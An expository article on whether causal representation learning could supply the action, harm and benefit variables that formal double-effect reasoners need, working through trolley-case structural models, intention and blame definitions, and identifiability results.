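# Causal representation learning as a source of action and effect variables for moral reasoning by machines

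## What is causal representation learning, and why would a moral reasoner want it?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to find causal variables, and the relations between them, in raw data such as images and video. A causal variable is a quantity that can act as a cause or an effect, such as the position of a hand, the speed of a car, or whether a door is open. A camera records only the brightness values of pixels, and no single value represents a hand or a door.

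This gap matters for any machine meant to follow a moral rule. To apply the rule "do not use a harm as a means to a good end", a program needs variables for the act, the harm and the benefit, and some account of how they are causally related. Existing formal systems for such rules start from a model in which a person has already written down those variables. Causal representation learning might instead learn them from camera images. Whether it can is an open question, and stating that question properly requires some background in moral philosophy and the theory of causation.

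### The doctrine of double effect

The rule about means is part of the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even where it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to the same good. The standard example compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will with one who destroys a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both kill the same number of people with the same certainty, but the doctrine forbids only the first bombing, because it uses the deaths as a means.

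Joseph Mangan gave the usual conditions in 1949, and all of them have to hold at once:

- The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- There is a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

Many writers add a duty to minimize the harm and to look for less harmful alternatives. Under the proportionality condition, a harm can be unacceptable even if nobody intended it, contrary to a common misreading. For example, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine acts wrongly even if the doctor intends only to relieve pain.

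The condition about means is the most plainly causal of Mangan's conditions, because it concerns how the good effect comes about. The proportionality condition requires a list of the effects and a weight for each. The remaining conditions depend on the kind of act and what the agent intends, and a causal model of bodies and vehicles does not contain those facts unless someone adds them.

In two well-known cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the first, a bystander can turn a switch and send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the second, the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a person in front of it. Many people accept turning the switch and reject the push, although each saves five and kills one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine explains these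 reactions. The pair still isolates the causal part, because the two cases differ in causal structure while the number of deaths stays the same.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and from background factors the model does not explain. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write the general equation as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the set of direct causes (the "parents") of Xᵢ and Uᵢ is the background factor. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and the equation cannot be rearranged to make the effect produce its cause.

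The switch case fits into a model with three variables. Let A be 1 if the bystander turns the switch and 0 otherwise, let H be 1 if the worker on the side track dies, and let B be 1 if the five survive. The equations are:

- A := D, where D is 1 if the bystander decides to act.
- H := A × W, where W is 1 if a worker is standing on the side track.
- B := max(A, R), where R is 1 if somebody frees the five in time.

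So the act causes both the harm and the benefit, but no arrow runs from the harm to the benefit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the background factors are independent of each other and that D, W and R equal 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively.

To an analyst who only reads accident reports, the worker's death would look like what saves the five. The five survived whenever the worker died, because the worker dies only if somebody turned the switch. When nobody died on the side track, the five survived in just 25% of cases.

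An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with a constant. If a falling beam kills the worker whatever the trolley does, the equation for H becomes H := 1, and the five survive with probability 55%. If a barrier protects the worker, the equation becomes H := 0, and the five still survive with probability 55%. By Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's definition, X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value rather than another changes the distribution of Y. The worker's death therefore has no effect on the survival of the five. A program that worked from correlations alone would have mistaken a side effect for a means and, under the doctrine of double effect, prohibited an act that may be permissible.

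Moral verdicts usually concern a particular case, though, so the reasoner needs a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened in that same case had one variable been different. To compute one, the reasoner infers the background factors from what it observed, replaces the equation for the variable being changed, and recalculates everything downstream. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example with the equation Y := 3X + U, where U is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone observes X = 2 and Y = 6.5, U must have been 0.5, so Y would have been exactly 3.5 had X been 1. Setting X to 1 in a new case gives only a spread of values around 3, because U is not yet known for that case.

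The same steps work on the trolley case. The bystander turned the switch, the worker died and the five lived, so D and W were both 1. R stays uncertain because the five would have lived with or without a rescuer. If we set H to 0 and keep A at 1, B is still 1, so the five would have lived even if the worker had not died.

In the push case, A is the push, H is the trolley striking the person, and one equation changes, to B := max(H, R). The bystander may observe the same values as before, with A, H and B all equal to 1. But if we remove the harm and keep the push, the five now survive only if a rescuer comes, which has a probability of 10%. This comparison is the means test, and some formal versions of the doctrine use a form of it.

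Nobody can observe counterfactuals, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that some critics consider them unscientific for that reason. A causal graph with probabilities attached is enough to predict the result of an intervention, but calculating a counterfactual requires the full equations, and different sets of equations can give all the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. A system that learned its causal model from data could therefore predict the results of its actions well and still have no definite answer to the means test.

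### Finding the variables

The hard part of the trolley model came before the calculation, when someone decided that the scene contained an act, a death and a rescue, and represented each with a variable.

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observed that most research on causality takes the causal variables as given, and they named "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations" as a central problem for AI. That is still the definition of the field. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes the aim in nearly the same terms, as recovering hidden variables and their causal structure from data such as images, text or time series.

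The history of AI that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen sketch helps explain causal representation learning. Early AI programs manipulated symbols and followed rules that people had supplied. Machine learning replaced the hand-made symbols with representations learned from data, but those representations captured only statistical regularities. Causal modelling added interventions but went back to hand-made variables. Causal representation learning tries to learn variables that also support interventions.

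The field assumes that a small number of latent variables generate the data. Nobody observes these variables directly, so a learner must infer them. Schölkopf and colleagues write X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where X is the observation, the S's are the latent causal variables and G is a non-linear function called the mixing function. G turns the latent variables into observations, as a camera turns positions and colours into pixels. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, but a dozen latent variables might describe the trolley scene well enough for a moral judgement.

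An encoder is a function meant to reverse the mixing and recover the latent variables from pixels. Theorists commonly assume that two different states of the world never produce the same image, since otherwise this recovery would be impossible even in principle. The assumption excludes cases such as a worker completely hidden behind a shed, whom no encoder can recover from a single frame.

In the system that Schölkopf and colleagues outline, an encoder maps an image to values for the background factors, structural equations turn these into causal variables, and a decoder turns the causal variables back into an image. Training adjusts all the parts until the output matches the input. However, designers often do not know the causal graph. The structural equations then become an unspecified part of the decoder, and a moral reasoner cannot inspect them.

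Pixels are poorly suited to serve as causal variables. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful, and that the background of a scene occupies different pixels in different images. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Described by the positions of finger and cube, the scene changes very little, but a great many pixels change, and all of them may if the lighting or camera angle also shifts. The example illustrates their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the world should usually disturb only a few of the true causal mechanisms. They derive it from the more general principle that the causal mechanisms of a system do not inform or influence one another. The hypothesis can guide a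 learner to prefer variables in which changes look local. A moral reasoner would also want such variables because the number of pixels that change is a poor measure of harm. A fatal accident in the distance may alter only a few dozen pixels, far fewer than a passing cloud that alters the whole frame and hurts nobody.

The latent variables must also be able to depend on one another. Schölkopf and colleagues note that much earlier work on separating the factors behind an image looked for statistically independent factors, which amounts to a causal graph with no arrows. In the trolley model, A and H are correlated because the act causes the harm, so a method that required independent factors would have to break them up into other variables.

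Realistic images don't prove that a model has learned the right variables. Moran and Aragam separate generation, where a model only has to produce realistic samples, from understanding, where its latent variables have to match the ones that produced the data. Models with different internal variables can generate the same distribution of images, so a video model might render a convincing trolley accident without containing any variable that tracks the worker's death. Ruling this out requires identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the latent variables up to some known ambiguity. Ordinary images alone are not enough to guarantee this when the mixing function is unrestricted.

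### A link that is mostly a proposal

In theory, the two fields fit together rather well. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) built a logical reasoner that checks an action against a formal version of the doctrine. They suggest placing it on top of any existing AI system, including a deep neural network, provided that the system "exposes a few parameters in its model". But the reasoner must be given what the agent knows about the world, which effects an action starts and stops, and how good or bad each effect is. Causal representation learning could in principle supply some of this, especially the effects, though their goodness or badness would have to come from elsewhere.

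Few works have tried to combine learning with causal moral judgement, and the closest do not go as far as learning variables from raw observations. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) aims to learn models of moral scenarios automatically, and criticises a related earlier model of intention and permissibility for putting no emphasis on learning. It treats learning a utility function, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are, as an important part of the task, but that is a different problem from finding the people and events in an image. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) changes a learning agent's reward signal so that the agent avoids blameworthy acts, and includes a procedure for learning which variables the agent may influence. Yet when it describes a problem as a structural causal model, the variables are "assumed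 known all at once".

The idea that learned causal variables could serve a moral reasoner is mostly a proposal, with little direct evidence for or against it. Most of the relevant results come from work on other problems. The motivating examples in Moran and Aragam, for instance, are gene expression and images, including microscope pictures of cells treated with drugs. Results from such data can show whether a method recovers a variable that an experimenter has changed. Applying them to harms and benefits requires a further argument, which has to start from what a moral reasoner needs from its variables.

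## What must the action and effect variables of a moral reasoner be like?

Researchers have built several formal systems that judge an action by its effects and the intention behind it. Because they tested these systems mostly on cases they had already analysed, the researchers say little about where the variables should come from. But each system's definitions determine what input it needs, and learned variables would have to provide that input.

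### One reasoner, condition by condition

The reasoner of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describes the world in fluents, which are facts that can hold at one time and not at another, such as a person being dead or a trolley being at a certain point on a track. An action starts some fluents and ends others. A utility function gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good and negative for bad. An action complies with the doctrine of double effect if it meets these conditions:

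- No rule forbids it. The system needs a ranking of actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory before it starts.
- Its net utility exceeds a set threshold. The program adds up the utilities of the fluents that the action starts, subtracts those of the fluents that it ends, and does so for every moment up to a chosen horizon.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one. An intention operator, written I(a, t, φ), states that agent a intends φ at time t.
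- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, proposed using the doctrine in AI that locks guns, but still left that condition to future work.

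To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions an entity involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the simulations, a trolley threatens two people. If the program deletes the third person, who stands on the side track, the switch still saves the two. If it deletes the person the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley. The program therefore permits the switch and rejects the push, since the two cases differ only on the condition about means.

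Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect". In their example, someone breaks a window with a bat. The window is part of both the blow and the breakage, so deleting it trivially removes the breakage. The answer is right in this case, because the blow did break the window, but the same overlap can produce a wrong one. Suppose a drug gives a patient a rash and, some days later, cures the patient's infection. Without the patient there is no cure, so the program would class the rash as a means to the cure, though the rash contributed nothing. A sound test would remove the rash and keep the patient.

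People supplied almost all the input to these simulations. They wrote the 39 statements that describe the switch case and the 38 for the push, and they set the utility of each death at −1. They also added an obligation to save the two people, from which the program derived the intention to save them. To check another AI system, the reasoner would need access to that system's intentions and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate why with two self-driving systems that have the same utility function and both hit a dog to avoid a human. If one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other complies with the doctrine.

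### Two trolley cases in four variables

The trolley model in the previous section had no variable for what happens to the trolley. Adding one makes it easier to compare the formal accounts. Let A be 1 if the bystander acts, S be 1 if something keeps the trolley off the five people, G be 1 if the five are safe, and H be 1 if the trolley hits the one person.

In the side-effect case, the bystander turns a switch. The equations are S = A, G = S and H = S, so the diversion both saves the five and leads to the hit. In the means case, the bystander pushes someone in front of the trolley. The equations are H = A, S = H and G = S, so the hit stops the trolley.

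If the bystander does nothing, all four variables are 0 in both cases, and if the bystander acts, all four are 1. Recordings of these events could never distinguish the two sets of equations, however many there were. Interventions do distinguish them:

| Values set from outside | Side-effect case | Means case |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | S = 1, H = 1, G = 1 | S = 1, H = 1, G = 1 |
| A = 1 and H = 0 | S = 1, G = 1 | S = 0, G = 0 |
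| A = 0 and H = 1 | S = 0, G = 0 | S = 1, G = 1 |
| A = 1 and S = 0 | H = 0, G = 0 | H = 1, G = 0 |

The row with A = 1 and H = 0 tests whether the hit is a means of saving the five. Without the hit, the five stay safe in the side-effect case and die in the means case.

### When the harm was not strictly necessary

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) applies this kind of test directly. HERA is a software library that checks actions against several ethical principles, including double effect. Its input is a "causal agency model", which contains true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, an equation for each consequence, a whole-number utility for each variable, and a list of what the agent intends with each action.

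HERA counts one event as a cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first (a "but-for cause"). A harm is a means if it is a but-for cause of something good. In one example, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The false belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthier. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, so HERA's utilitarian principle permits the lie. Its double-effect principle forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his better health, since he would not have exercised without it.

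A but-for definition of cause can miss a harm that brought about the good outcome if a backup would otherwise have done so. Suppose the bystander in the means case has a helper, who will roll a heavy crate onto the track if the pushed person misses the trolley. Let C be 1 if the helper rolls the crate, so that C = A × (1 − H) and S = max(H, C). The pushed person hits the trolley, so the helper doesn't roll the crate. If we set H to 0, the helper rolls the crate and the five are still safe. Under HERA's definition, the hit was therefore not a means, and the push would pass the condition, even though the trolley stopped because it struck a person.

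The theory of actual causation, which concerns causes in a single case, was developed to deal with such backups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a definition with three parts. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change X, the outcome does not happen.
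- X contains nothing superfluous, which matters when the cause is a combination of several events.

In their example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. But Billy did not throw, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause. The same reasoning applies to the crate, which did not roll. If we hold C at 0 and set H to 0, the five die. The hit therefore caused their rescue, and the push fails the condition after all. Lindner and colleagues know of these richer definitions but set them aside as irrelevant to their examples. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* applies related ideas to a learning agent.

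A person has to write every part of a HERA model, and Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation. They would like robots to acquire such models by observing actions or talking to people.

### Intention as another counterfactual

HERA and the logical reasoner both take the agent's intentions, or the obligations behind them, as input. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) calculates the intentions instead. It represents a case as an influence diagram, a causal graph with additional nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent values. The program first finds the decision with the highest expected utility. The intention is the smallest set of nodes whose removal would change that decision. In the trolley problem, removing the nodes for the five people would leave the agent no reason to turn the switch,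 so saving them is intended. The agent would still turn it without the nodes for the person on the side track, so hitting that person is a side effect.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested the model against human judgement. A hundred people read trolley stories in 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on the tracks. They judged whether turning the switch was permissible and whether the agent did it in order to kill. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97. However, all 11 versions used the same track layout and differed only in who was on the tracks. The correlation is therefore evidence about how people weigh lives and infer motives, but hardly any evidence about whether the model separates means from side effects. For that distinction the researchers relied on earlier findings, and they had drawn the nodes themselves.

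Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a similar idea with structural equations. An agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative to the act would be at least as good once that variable had the value the act would give it. Suppose saving the five has a utility of 5 and the hit has a utility of −1, so acting has a total utility of 4 in both trolley cases. Now suppose the bystander does nothing but the one person gets hit anyway (the table row with A = 0 and H = 1). In the means case, the hit still saves the five and the total is still 4, so the bystander's only reason to push was to bring about the hit, and the bystander therefore intended it. In the side-effect case, the five die and the total is −1, so the bystander did not intend the hit.

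This differs from the means test, in which we keep the act and remove the harm. In the crate example, a simple means test doesn't flag the push, but the intention test does. If the bystander does nothing and the person is hit anyway, the trolley stops and the outcome has the same value as the outcome of pushing.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blame for each outcome. They subtract the outcome's probability given an alternative from its probability given the act, counting a negative result as zero. They reduce the difference if the alternative would have been a greater burden on the agent. The degree of blame is the highest value over all alternatives. Suppose that six people will die unless someone pulls a lever, and that pulling it saves none of the first five but cuts the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. Someone who leaves the lever alone bears no blame for the first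 five deaths. If pulling the lever is no burden, the blame for the sixth death is 0.8.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner decide which value of a variable the agent intends by picking the best outcome the agent considers possible, but the agent may have no influence over that outcome. For example, a recommendation algorithm might gain the most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends this even though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead define intention for particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. Whoever models the case still chooses the model's chance variables,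 decisions and utilities.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that utilities alone don't determine intentions. Most people would value winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. The accounts that calculate intention mostly avoid this objection because they also use the agent's beliefs about what its actions can achieve, but someone has to supply those beliefs.

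### Seven requirements

These accounts define causation and intention differently, but together they imply seven requirements for learned variables.

1. The act, the benefit and the harm need separate nodes. In both trolley cases G and H always have the same value unless someone intervenes, so a learner that looks for a compact description has good reason to merge them into one variable. The means test then becomes impossible, because nothing can remove the harm and leave the benefit free to respond. Merging harms with each other causes trouble as well. In the case of the six people, a single variable for "somebody dies" would be 1 whatever the agent did, and the blame of 0.8 for the sixth death would vanish. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make a related point about planning systems that treat each state of the world as one indivisible item. Someone would have to break those states into components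 before the reasoner could tell good effects from bad.

2. The program must be able to set each node alone. When it sets H to 0, only the equation for H may change, and everything else has to follow from the remaining equations. Deleting the patient along with the rash breaks this rule. A learned coordinate that mixed "person hit" with "trolley on the side track" would break it too. Setting that coordinate to 0 would put the trolley back on the main track, and a hit that was only a side effect would look like a means.

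3. The arrows between the effects must be right. A model that predicts the result of every available action can still have them wrong. If it predicts that acting makes S, H and G all 1 and that doing nothing leaves them at 0, it is correct about both trolley cases and cannot tell them apart. This is a higher standard than a planner usually has to meet, since a planner can choose well if it knows what follows from each action.

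4. The model must give counterfactual answers for the single case, so it needs full equations and not just a graph with probabilities. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, rank this as the most demanding of three levels of causal model. Actual causation also requires a record of what happened, for example that the crate did not roll. A program that only judges actions in advance doesn't have that record, but it still has to ask what would happen in one and the same situation under two different actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention makes exactly this comparison and then averages over the situations that the agent thinks possible.

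5. Each node needs a meaning and a value. The equations are the same whether H stands for a person or an empty crate, yet the moral verdict depends on which it is. HERA offers a partial way to learn values. In one example, a robot does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise good things and condemn bad ones 80% of the time. After it has seen someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its belief that double effect permits killing falls from 0.50 to 0.20. But the robot already had a variable for cakes and another for deaths, and it could recognize both when people reacted to them.

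6. The model must represent the agent's beliefs and aims. Ward and colleagues discuss a man called Louis who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A correct model of the street has one variable for the death of this one man. Louis's own model has two, one for his uncle and one for a stranger, and only his own model gives the right answer, that he did not intend to kill the man he hit. Aims can also include later actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track where turning a switch to save one person sends the trolley towards five others, unless the agent then turns a second switch that sends it down an empty track. Turning the first switch seems permissible only if the agent plans to turn the second. Whether an observer can infer such plans from behaviour is a separate problem. HERA's models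 do not represent agents explicitly at all, whereas those of Hammond and colleagues give each agent its own decisions and utilities.

7. The description must have a level of detail at which harm and means can come apart. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how much depends on this with a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only a collision with the person on it stops the trolley. If one variable stands for the trolley hitting the person and another for the person dying, the agent who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. HERA's double-effect rule would change its verdict in the same way. With separate variables, and with the negative utility on the death alone, the death does not stop the trolley and the rule permits pulling the lever. With a single variable, the rule forbids it.

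More detail is not always better. A fine enough description could also excuse the push, because the bystander needs a heavy body on the track but does not need the person to die. One remedy is to count the hit itself as a harm, but that is a decision about values, not causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them. If so, the right level of detail depends partly on what the agent can imagine, which video of the track does not record.

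## When can causal variables be recovered from raw observations at all?

Ordinary images alone do not generally determine the variables behind them. Results showing that these variables can be recovered therefore either add something to the images, such as a label, an intervention or a second camera, or restrict what the scene and the camera can be like, and most do both.

### Why images alone do not settle the variables

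Let Z₁ be a trolley's speed and Z₂ a worker's distance from the switch. Measure each as a deviation from its average, in standard deviations, and suppose that the two are independent and follow the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

- W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2
- W₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

The new variables each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. Let g be the true mixing function, and let g′ undo the rotation and then apply g. A model with variables W₁ and W₂ and mixing function g′ produces the same images as the true model, with the same frequencies.

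Still, each new variable mixes speed and distance. Each correlates with both of the original variables at 1/√2, or about 0.71, though the correlation between W₂ and Z₁ is negative. If a program raises W₁ and holds W₂ fixed, the trolley speeds up and the worker moves further away. So the model fits the data perfectly, but changing one of its variables while holding the other fixed never changes the speed alone.

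When the mixing is linear, the rotation problem arises only for normally distributed latent variables, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. For example, two independent variables that are spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where the largest possible value of W₁ leaves only one possible value for W₂. The rotated variables are no longer independent, so a learner that looks for independent variables can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on this.

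Independence is not enough to recover the original variables when they are mixed nonlinearly, as they are in a camera image. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that with unrestricted mixing functions there is always "an infinity of solutions". For example, suppose two independent variables are each evenly spread, so that together they fill a square. Stretching each variable until it is normally distributed, rotating the pair, and squeezing each result until it is evenly spread again produces a new pair. This pair is also independent and fills the same square, so independence cannot distinguish it from the original. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a more extreme construction from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's fuller 1999 version. Given any two observed variables, one can compute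 a quantity from them that is independent of the first. If independence were the only test, any single pixel could therefore be accepted as one of the true components.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applied the same reasoning to disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor. It proves that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. The old and new variables therefore give two models that fit the images equally well, and a representation that separates the factors of one mixes those of the other. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a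 similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not remove the ambiguity.

This was a problem for the beta-VAE and its relatives. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network with an encoder that turns an input into numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes any departure of the numbers from a fixed distribution, usually independent standard normals. The beta-VAE multiplies this penalty by a constant, beta, to push the numbers towards independence, in the hope that each will follow one factor. But the rotated pair is exactly as independent as the true pair, so the penalty cannot favour the true one. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that choosing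 another fixed distribution does not help either.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using the beta-VAE and five related methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. When the settings that scored best on one dataset were used on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 59.3% of trials.

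Some of these models did separate the factors well, and real images may have structure that the theorem doesn't account for. But Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Someone who trained such a model for a moral reasoner without those labels might not be able to tell whether it was a good one.

### What counts as recovering a variable

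Under the strictest definition, a model is identifiable if no two different parameter settings give the same distribution of observations. Hardly any model of images could meet this standard, because images don't determine whether speed should be measured in metres per second or miles per hour. Theorists therefore state which ambiguities remain.

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, illustrate a mild ambiguity with a row of dominoes. One model numbers the dominoes from the front and records whether each is standing, while another numbers them from the back and records whether each has fallen. The two models contain the same information and, after translation, predict the same effects for every intervention.

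Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, sort the ambiguities into grades. Applied to speed and distance, the grades allow a learner to return the following:

| What remains ambiguous | What the learner might return for Z₁ and Z₂ |
|---|---|
| Order, scale and zero point of each variable | 3Z₂ + 1 and −2Z₁ |
| Order, and a reversible curve applied to each variable | Z₂ + Z₂³ and −2Z₁ |
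| A linear mix within a group | Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₂ − Z₁ |
| Any smooth reversible mix within a group | Z₁ and Z₂ + Z₁² |

Block identifiability, in the bottom row, is the weakest of these grades, but it still guarantees that the learned group contains all the information about speed and distance and none about, say, the colour of the sky. The rotated pair belongs to the row above.

Researchers use several scores to measure recovery, and the rotated pair shows how much they differ. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the best one-to-one matching between true and learned variables and averages the absolute values of the matched correlations. The rotated pair gets the lowest score possible for any rotation of these two variables, yet that score is still a respectable-looking 0.71. A rotation by an angle θ produces correlations of size cos θ and sin θ, and the matching uses whichever is larger.

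R² is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression can predict from the learned variables. If the regression uses both learned variables, W₁ and W₂, it recovers the speed exactly and R² is 1. If it uses W₁ alone, R² is 0.5. A high R² from a group of learned variables therefore shows that the group contains the information, but not that the learner has separated it into a single variable.

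Structural Hamming distance counts the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned causal graph into the true one. Speed and distance are independent here, so the true graph has no arrows. A graph of the rotated pair has none either, so it gets a perfect score of 0 even though both of its variables are wrong.

### Labels and time

Khemakhem and colleagues' identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses an extra observation that comes with each image, such as a class label, the time or an earlier frame. They assume that the latent variables are independent once this observation is known, and that their distributions change with its value.

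Suppose the label is the weather. On dry days speed and distance both have variance 1, but on wet days the variance of speed rises to 4. The covariance of the rotated pair is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 on dry days and −1.5 on wet ones. The rotated variables are therefore dependent on wet days, and a learner that requires independence under every label can reject them.

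The label has to affect the variables differently. If both variances rose to 4, the rotated pair would stay independent, as it would if wet weather changed only the average speed. When the distributions change in the right ways and different scenes produce different images, the iVAE can handle a mixing function of any shape. It recovers the variables except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each one. If, roughly speaking, only the averages change, the recovered variables can still be linear mixtures of the true ones.

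The independence assumption is the difficulty for a moral reasoner. A trolley that hits someone is likely to kill them in any weather, so a weather label cannot make the hit and the death independent. The assumption holds only if the label accounts for every connection between the latent variables, and a moral reasoner has to examine those connections to apply the means test.

Observations over time can also help identify the variables. Suppose that at each step the speed keeps 0.9 of its previous deviation from the average and the distance keeps 0.1, with fresh noise added to both. Each variable then depends only on its own past, so the model has two arrows. For the rotated pair, the next value of W₁ is 0.5W₁ − 0.4W₂ plus noise, and the next value of W₂ is 0.5W₂ − 0.4W₁ plus noise, which takes four arrows. A learner that favors sparse mechanisms (models with few arrows) will therefore choose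 speed and distance. If both variables kept the same share of their past deviation, however, the rotation would add no arrows and the ambiguity would remain.

Yao and colleagues describe a family of methods for sequences in which an action, sometimes the agent's own, changes how a few variables develop while the rest develop as usual. These methods can separate the affected variables from the unaffected ones if no variable influences another within the same time step. Whether this assumption holds depends partly on the camera's frame rate. At one frame per second, a push, a collision and a rescue may all happen between two frames, and their effects on one another then look instantaneous.

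### Interventions on one variable at a time

Since 2023, much of the theory has assumed several datasets, called environments, that differ because of interventions on the latent variables. The interventions in the trolley examples were hard, meaning they cut a variable off from its causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes but leaves them some influence, as when wet rails weaken the brakes.

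One way to use hard interventions compares two environments that target the same variable. Take a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and intervene on Z₂ twice, drawing its values first from a distribution q and then from a different distribution r. The joint densities are:

- p(z₁) · q(z₂) · p(z₃ | z₂)
- p(z₁) · r(z₂) · p(z₃ | z₂)

Dividing the first density by the second leaves only q(z₂)/r(z₂). The densities of the images have the same ratio, because the camera turns the variables into images in the same way in both environments. A learner can therefore compute a quantity that depends only on Z₂ from the images alone, without knowing what Z₂ is. Repeating this for each variable separates all the variables.

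The comparison requires knowing which two environments share a target, which von Kügelgen and colleagues assumed in 2023. Varıcı and colleagues removed this requirement in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) by adding data without interventions, which lets the learner find the correct pairs. Given two sufficiently different hard interventions on every variable, they recover the latent variables and the causal graph without restricting the form of the causal equations.

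With only one intervention per variable, a learner can look for quantities whose distributions stay the same under an intervention. An intervention does not change the distribution of any variable that is not downstream of it. For example, an intervention on the worker's distance does not change the distribution of the trolley's speed, but it changes the distributions of both W₁ and W₂. Guarantees of this kind often also depend on assumptions about the form of the equations. Squires and colleagues assumed that both the causal model and the mixing were linear, Ahuja and colleagues allowed polynomial mixing, and Buchholz and colleagues combined a linear causal model with general nonlinear mixing.

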